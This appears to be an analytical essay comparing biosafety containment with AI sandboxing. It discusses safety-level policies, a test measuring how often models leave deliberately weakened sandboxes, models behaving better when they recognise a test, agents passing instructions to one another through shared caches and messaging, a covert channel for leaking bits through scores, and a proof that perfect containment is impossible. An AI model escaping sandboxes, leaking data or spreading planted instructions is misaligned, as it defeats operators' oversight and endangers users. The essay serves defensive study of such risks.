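Waste treatment carries over least well to AI systems. The nearest equivalent to killing a sample is reducing an output to a form that can carry very little information. If an evaluator needs only a score from 0 to 100, the system can discard everything else, and each run then releases less than seven bits. A thousand runs could still release about 6,700 bits, enough for 26 encryption keys of 256 bits each, if the agents could control their scores exactly and somebody outside could read each one.

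Commissioning tests carry over to AI systems almost unchanged, except for who does the testing. Engineers can check a laboratory's seals with air pressure, without a live virus. A sandbox may have gaps that only a capable attacker would find, so Anthropic's new rules have the model itself look for them. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* describes the new rules as turning containment from a single technical control into an operating process, and BSL-4 laboratories already run containment that way.

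Reporting is the easiest safeguard to copy, but it has a weakness in both fields because the organisation that had the accident also keeps the records. A company or laboratory could make later tampering detectable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its incident log every week. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log that reveals nothing about its contents but no longer matches if anyone edits an old entry. It would not expose entries that were false when written or incidents that were never recorded.

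### Anthropic's AI safety levels

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The 2024 announcement *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the policy's AI Safety Level (ASL) standards as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels". The standards start at ASL-1, which covers models with very basic abilities, such as chess programs, and become stricter as abilities increase. The policy required Anthropic to apply the next standard when a model reached a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with making biological weapons.

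According to Anthropic (2026), the planned ASL-3 safeguards for released models had four layers:

1. Access controls match the safeguards to the user, with extra vetting for partners who need looser ones.
2. Classifiers check requests and answers as the model produces them.
3. Slower monitors examine the conversations in more detail afterwards.
4. A rapid-response procedure finds and repairs new ways of tricking the model.

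A separate security standard protected the model's weights from theft. Both standards mainly addressed people who might misuse or steal a model, whereas a biosafety level is mainly meant to contain the microbe.

The analogy between AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and biosafety levels is also looser than their shared numbering suggests. Biologists keep a microbe's risk group separate from the laboratory's biosafety level, but an ASL combined the two, since a model's abilities determined its safeguards. Risk also depends on deployment, because the same model can pose a modest risk in a chat window and a serious one as an agent with administrator rights.

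#### How much anyone knows about a new model

Critics of the analogy can point out that a microbe's hazards are much better known than a new model's. Doctors have seen patients infected with the microbe, and researchers have often measured the dose that infects an animal. Evidence about a new model comes largely from tests designed by its developer, and a model may fail a test only because the tester prompted it badly. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company also could not confidently predict how much those abilities might grow before the next round of tests.

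In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out this threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

Biosafety deals with unknown hazards by starting with strict containment. BSL-4 covers microbes known to be deadly and close relatives whose risk nobody has established. The equivalent for AI would be to hold every new frontier model under the strictest containment until tests had cleared it. This would be expensive, and it would still require a test good enough to clear a model. The objection is therefore strongest against safeguards that switch on at a measured threshold. Developers can cut a sandbox off from the internet without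 estimating what the model can do, although a capable model is more likely to find a way round the restriction.

#### What replaced the levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 introduced a roadmap of safety goals and risk reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. A later update allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request an outside review of those reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main chapters cover recommendations for the industry, the roadmap, the risk reports and governance, while the safety levels have moved to an appendix of notes.

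The World Health Organization made a similar change in 2020, when its laboratory manual put risk assessment ahead of fixed levels. The drawback is also similar, since a risk report is harder for an outsider to check than a fixed list of safeguards. Outside review therefore matters more under the new policy than under the old one.

### What biosafety offers, and a critique from 2018

The best argument for borrowing from biosafety is that its rules are specific. AI policies are full of terms such as "risk management" and "third-party audit", which almost anyone can endorse because they require little. A BSL-4 checklist specifies which door to test, how to test it and how often. BSL-4 rules also show that governments already accept expensive precautions for research that could harm people outside the laboratory.

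Many rules in high-containment laboratories do not depend on facts about microbes. Drills, near-miss reports, inspections and the ban on working with a safeguard out of order are designed for staff who get tired, cut corners and dislike admitting mistakes, as people who work with AI also do. These rules are therefore safer to borrow than rules about airflow or filters, though laboratory accident data are too patchy to show how much each one helps.

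In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) reviewed the literature on containing artificial general intelligence, which they treated as potentially malicious software. They objected to stovepiping, which means building controls that do not work together or share information, but they did not argue that containment is hopeless. In their view, stovepiping concentrates risk and leaves isolated weaknesses that a capable system might exploit. Their critique bears on how safeguards borrowed from other fields fit together.

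The paper contains no experiment. Its examples (hidden commands to voice assistants, doctored images, an automated hacking tool) show that attackers can fool AI systems, but they don't show that stovepiping caused the failures. The events at OpenAI do fit the criticism of stovepiping well, because the leaders handling the July response never heard about the agents' message board.

The integration that Pittman and colleagues discuss need not conflict with keeping layers independent, because layers can share observations without sharing controls. For example, a network filter can send its alerts to the team that runs the monitor while keeping its own machine, password and administrators. Integration creates a shared point of failure if one console can switch off every safeguard.

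### Siren and the deliberately weakened sandbox

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports what agents do when a sandbox has a hole. Siren, their test at Anthropic, gives a model a routine software task in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Something outside the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or an imitation internet service, would help with the task. Nobody tells the model to leave or gives it permission to.

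*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers combined 26 environments with tasks and forms of pressure, such as deadlines, to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. They tested six Claude models on the same scenarios, without the safeguards that ship with the products. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a hardened outer sandbox surrounded the weakened test sandboxes so that no model could reach real systems.

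Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and misaligned use, which is use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the three in the Claude 5.5 series) reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. That rate was 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. The difference of at least sixteenfold between Mythos 5 and the newest models is a good reason not to carry a safety assessment over from one version to the next. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models behave better, although training on respecting boundaries may have contributed.

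The researchers then changed the instructions and the tools:

| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure | At most 6 percentage points |
| Removing wording that put the model in charge of its machine, or asked for a thorough search and an account of it | A drop of 23 to 26 points for five of the six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting faults in the sandbox | 7 to 33 points lower |
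| Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules about its boundary | 68 to 96 per cent lower |
| The description, the reporting tool and auto mode together | Down to between 0 and 3.7 per cent of scenarios |

The fourth row gives a relative reduction. If a model reached outside in 30 per cent of scenarios, a 96 per cent reduction would lower that to 1.2 per cent, and a 68 per cent reduction to 9.6 per cent. One rule required the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it had not received. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5.

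Unlike OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face incident, Siren tested the description on its own, so it is better evidence that plain rules have a large effect. Its pressure results also suggest that telling an agent "you have full control of this machine" to reduce its hesitation may do more harm than setting a tight deadline.

Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren cannot support that conclusion, because every wall in it was built with a hole, and nobody compared the rules with repairing the hole. According to 杨, Anthropic itself cautions that the measures do not replace correct configuration and that the rates are not probabilities for real use.

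### Cooperation as a layer

Unlike a microbe, an AI agent can respect its boundary, stop when it lacks access and report faults. The reporting tool is especially valuable because it turns the agent's ability to search into a defence. An agent that reports an open connection has tested the sandbox without extra effort from the operator, who can then close the gap before a less cooperative agent arrives.

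It is hard to know how far to rely on this layer. The newest models still reached outside in up to about 2 per cent of Siren's scenarios when the sandbox and its rules were described to them. If each run has an independent 2 per cent chance of this, the chance that at least one of 100 agents reaches outside is 87 per cent. One agent may be enough if it can leave a note for the others. These figures apply only where the sandbox has a hole and something tempting lies beyond it, but that is when an operator needs this layer.

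The model's cooperation can also fail for the same reason as other layers. A planted instruction may override the operator's rules. A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did, may break those rules without recognising that they apply.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that the company's safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. It judges them only "somewhat likely" to do so when misalignment is undetected and pervades a model's behaviour. Anthropic considers severe misalignment of that kind very unlikely, so its argument relies most on the model's disposition where the other safeguards are weakest.

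An operator should therefore write the rules and provide the reporting tool, both of which take almost no resources, and design the remaining layers to work even if the agent ignores both.

### Models that recognise a test

Evidence that a model cooperates comes mostly from tests, and models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a finding from Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2. Investigators using tools that read the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

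A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can make its behaviour look much better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

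Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found the opposite pattern overall. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six made the right choice less often in the tests when they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured substantially raised its success rate, and naming the wrong objective lowered that rate.

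The two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because peralice's sentence announced a test and described it as a measure of behaviour. A model may bypass a restriction when it treats a test as a hard problem to solve, but it will stop if it treats the test as being about respecting restrictions.

This makes Siren's results harder to interpret. The six boundary rules set out how a model should behave, but they also hint strongly at what the tester wants to see. Some of the 68 to 96 per cent reduction could come from that hint. This might not matter much in practice, since an operator who puts the same rules in a product gives the same hint there. It would matter if a model learned to distinguish real work from a test by other signs. The best check is to compare the rates in tests with those in real use, and Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track this gap.

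This doubt does not arise with microbes, because a virus in a test chamber responds to the conditions there, regardless of what the experimenter hopes to learn.

### Three products and three boundaries

A sandbox also has to suit the people who use the product. Anthropic built a different one for each of three products.

| | claude.ai (running code in a chat) | Claude Code | Claude Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
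| Where commands run | Anthropic's servers | The developer's computer | A virtual machine on the user's computer |
| Boundary | A gVisor container that lasts for one session | An operating-system sandbox | The virtual machine |
| Files within reach | None on the user's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing | The folders the user shares |
| What the user must judge | Nothing | Commands that need more access | Which folders and connections to add |
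| Cost | Starting a container; Claude can do less | Little delay, but the user needs expertise | Starting a full virtual machine |

Claude.ai faces the same threats as any cloud company. Anthropic has to protect its own servers and isolate customers from one another, and most of the work before launch went into ordinary network configuration and logins. The agent has no access to the user's files, so it can neither damage them nor work on them in place.

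Claude Code gives up some of that protection to be useful on a real project, and relies on developers to judge exceptions. Users who are less able to judge exceptions need more limits set in advance, so Cowork's boundary has no exceptions for its less technical users to approve.

Cowork's design has since become less strict. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant it an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the entire product stopped working. Anthropic moved the harness out and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still answer the user and help with the fault. It also moved out the local connectors, programs that link Claude to other software, partly because some of them have to work with programs on the host.

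Anthropic thinks moving the harness has minimal effect, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks code the agent runs can reach. But the harness reads untrusted text and now runs on the user's computer, and the virtual machine's boundary no longer covers the connectors. Companies have to decide which connectors to allow, as they would with any other software.

Ending a session clears less than it used to because Claude's products increasingly keep memories, project notes and the state of scheduled tasks between sessions. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in any of these would return every time the agent starts. Wiping the sandbox and then restoring the agent's memory can therefore bring back the attack.

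### Dangerous-capability tests and training

In a product, the model's training, the filters on its requests and answers, and the sandbox all help prevent harm. Testers deliberately remove some of these safeguards when they test for dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic did in the tests involved in its incidents. The sandbox has to compensate for the missing safeguards, so it must be stronger than the one the same model would need as an office assistant.

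Biologists use the same reasoning when they choose precautions based on the procedure. By that standard, OpenAI had its priorities backwards before July, because it had fewer safeguards around its research workloads than around its products.

Strict isolation is also easier to provide in a test than in deployment. A deployed coding agent needs the customer's project, a package registry and a login. A test can usually run on invented data with packages copied in advance, and halting it harms no customer. The main exception is a test of how an agent would perform with a human attacker's resources, which is why AISI allowed internet access.

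Training adds a risk that is smaller in products and ordinary tests. Training rewards a model for finishing tasks, so if an escape helps it finish one, training may make future escapes more likely, much as OpenAI's training reinforced improvised communication between agents. Fixing the vulnerability later does not undo this change in the model. The closest biological parallel is a microbe adapting to the conditions in which a laboratory grows it.

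Siren's results may not apply during training either, because it used finished models, and a partly trained model may not yet have learned to follow a list of rules. During capability tests and training, the operator should expect less cooperation from the model and check the boundary more often.

### Green on separately sandboxed agents

On 30 September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the wider question in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), which mostly aims to assess other people's arguments. Part of his account concerns poor security practice. For instance, when OpenAI rebuilt its package mirror in July, it did not fix a flaw in the machine's Linux kernel that had been public for weeks. Green also suspects that the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, since outside investigators keep finding more traces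 of agent activity on public websites.

Green's more general argument concerns agents that never break out of their sandboxes. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes but instructed one another through a shared package cache. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Green imagines personal assistants belonging to different people doing the same through email, Slack or WhatsApp. He writes that this has "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs": an instruction that takes over an agent, and an agent that passes the instruction on. OpenAI has shown that such self-copying instructions can work, although Green had not seen one in the wild.

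A sandbox around each assistant would not prevent this, because the assistant's job is to read and send messages. The owner therefore cannot close that channel the way OpenAI could close its mirror.

The comparison with disease fits unusually well here, because a planted instruction spreads by contact and the outbreak dies out if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average. If each agent messages 50 others and 0.1 per cent of recipients obey the instruction, each compromised agent compromises 0.05 others on average and the outbreak fades. If 5 per cent obey, the number is 2.5 and the outbreak grows. These rates are the lowest and highest in the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.7, and they serve only as an illustration, since real messages would differ from those in a benchmark. At the higher rate, limiting each agent to fewer than 20 recipients without approval would stop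 the growth.

Public health measures therefore carry over to this case better than laboratory walls do. Companies that run such assistants would need to detect a spreading instruction, trace which agents received it and suspend them together.

### What the 2021 impossibility proof covers

A theoretical argument seems to make all these efforts pointless. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues used a classic result in computer science to argue that total containment is impossible. They imagined a container that runs a program only after establishing that it will not harm people. The proof shows that no such check can work for every program:

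1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, and build a new one that runs it to the end and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if the original one eventually finishes. If the original runs for ever, the harmful step never comes.
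4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether the original one finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program. The perfect checker cannot exist.

The argument is valid, and it rules out a screening program that sorts all possible software into safe and harmful without error. It applies to ordinary software as well as superintelligence. Fred Cohen showed in the 1980s that no program can recognise every computer virus, but companies still run virus scanners because catching most viruses is worthwhile.

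The proof does not rule out a checker that may refuse programs when it is unsure. Such a checker can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it will also reject some harmless ones. A checker that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so the practical question is how many useful programs a cautious checker can still approve. Real computers also have limited memory, and operators can limit how long a program runs. Under those limits, a checker could in principle determine whether a program is harmful, although doing so could take far too long.

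A reference monitor only has to allow or refuse each request as it comes, so a sandbox does not have to predict what a program will do.

The proof matters more when a request is permitted, because someone still has to judge whether an edited file, a message or a piece of advice will hurt anyone, and no program can judge every case correctly. The better the boundary around an agent, the more of the remaining risk lies in its approved outputs. That risk was a small part of the trouble in 2026. The failures that year began with a mirror connected on both sides, a network that nobody had checked and access that the testers had granted themselves, all of which an operator can find without solving Turing's problem.
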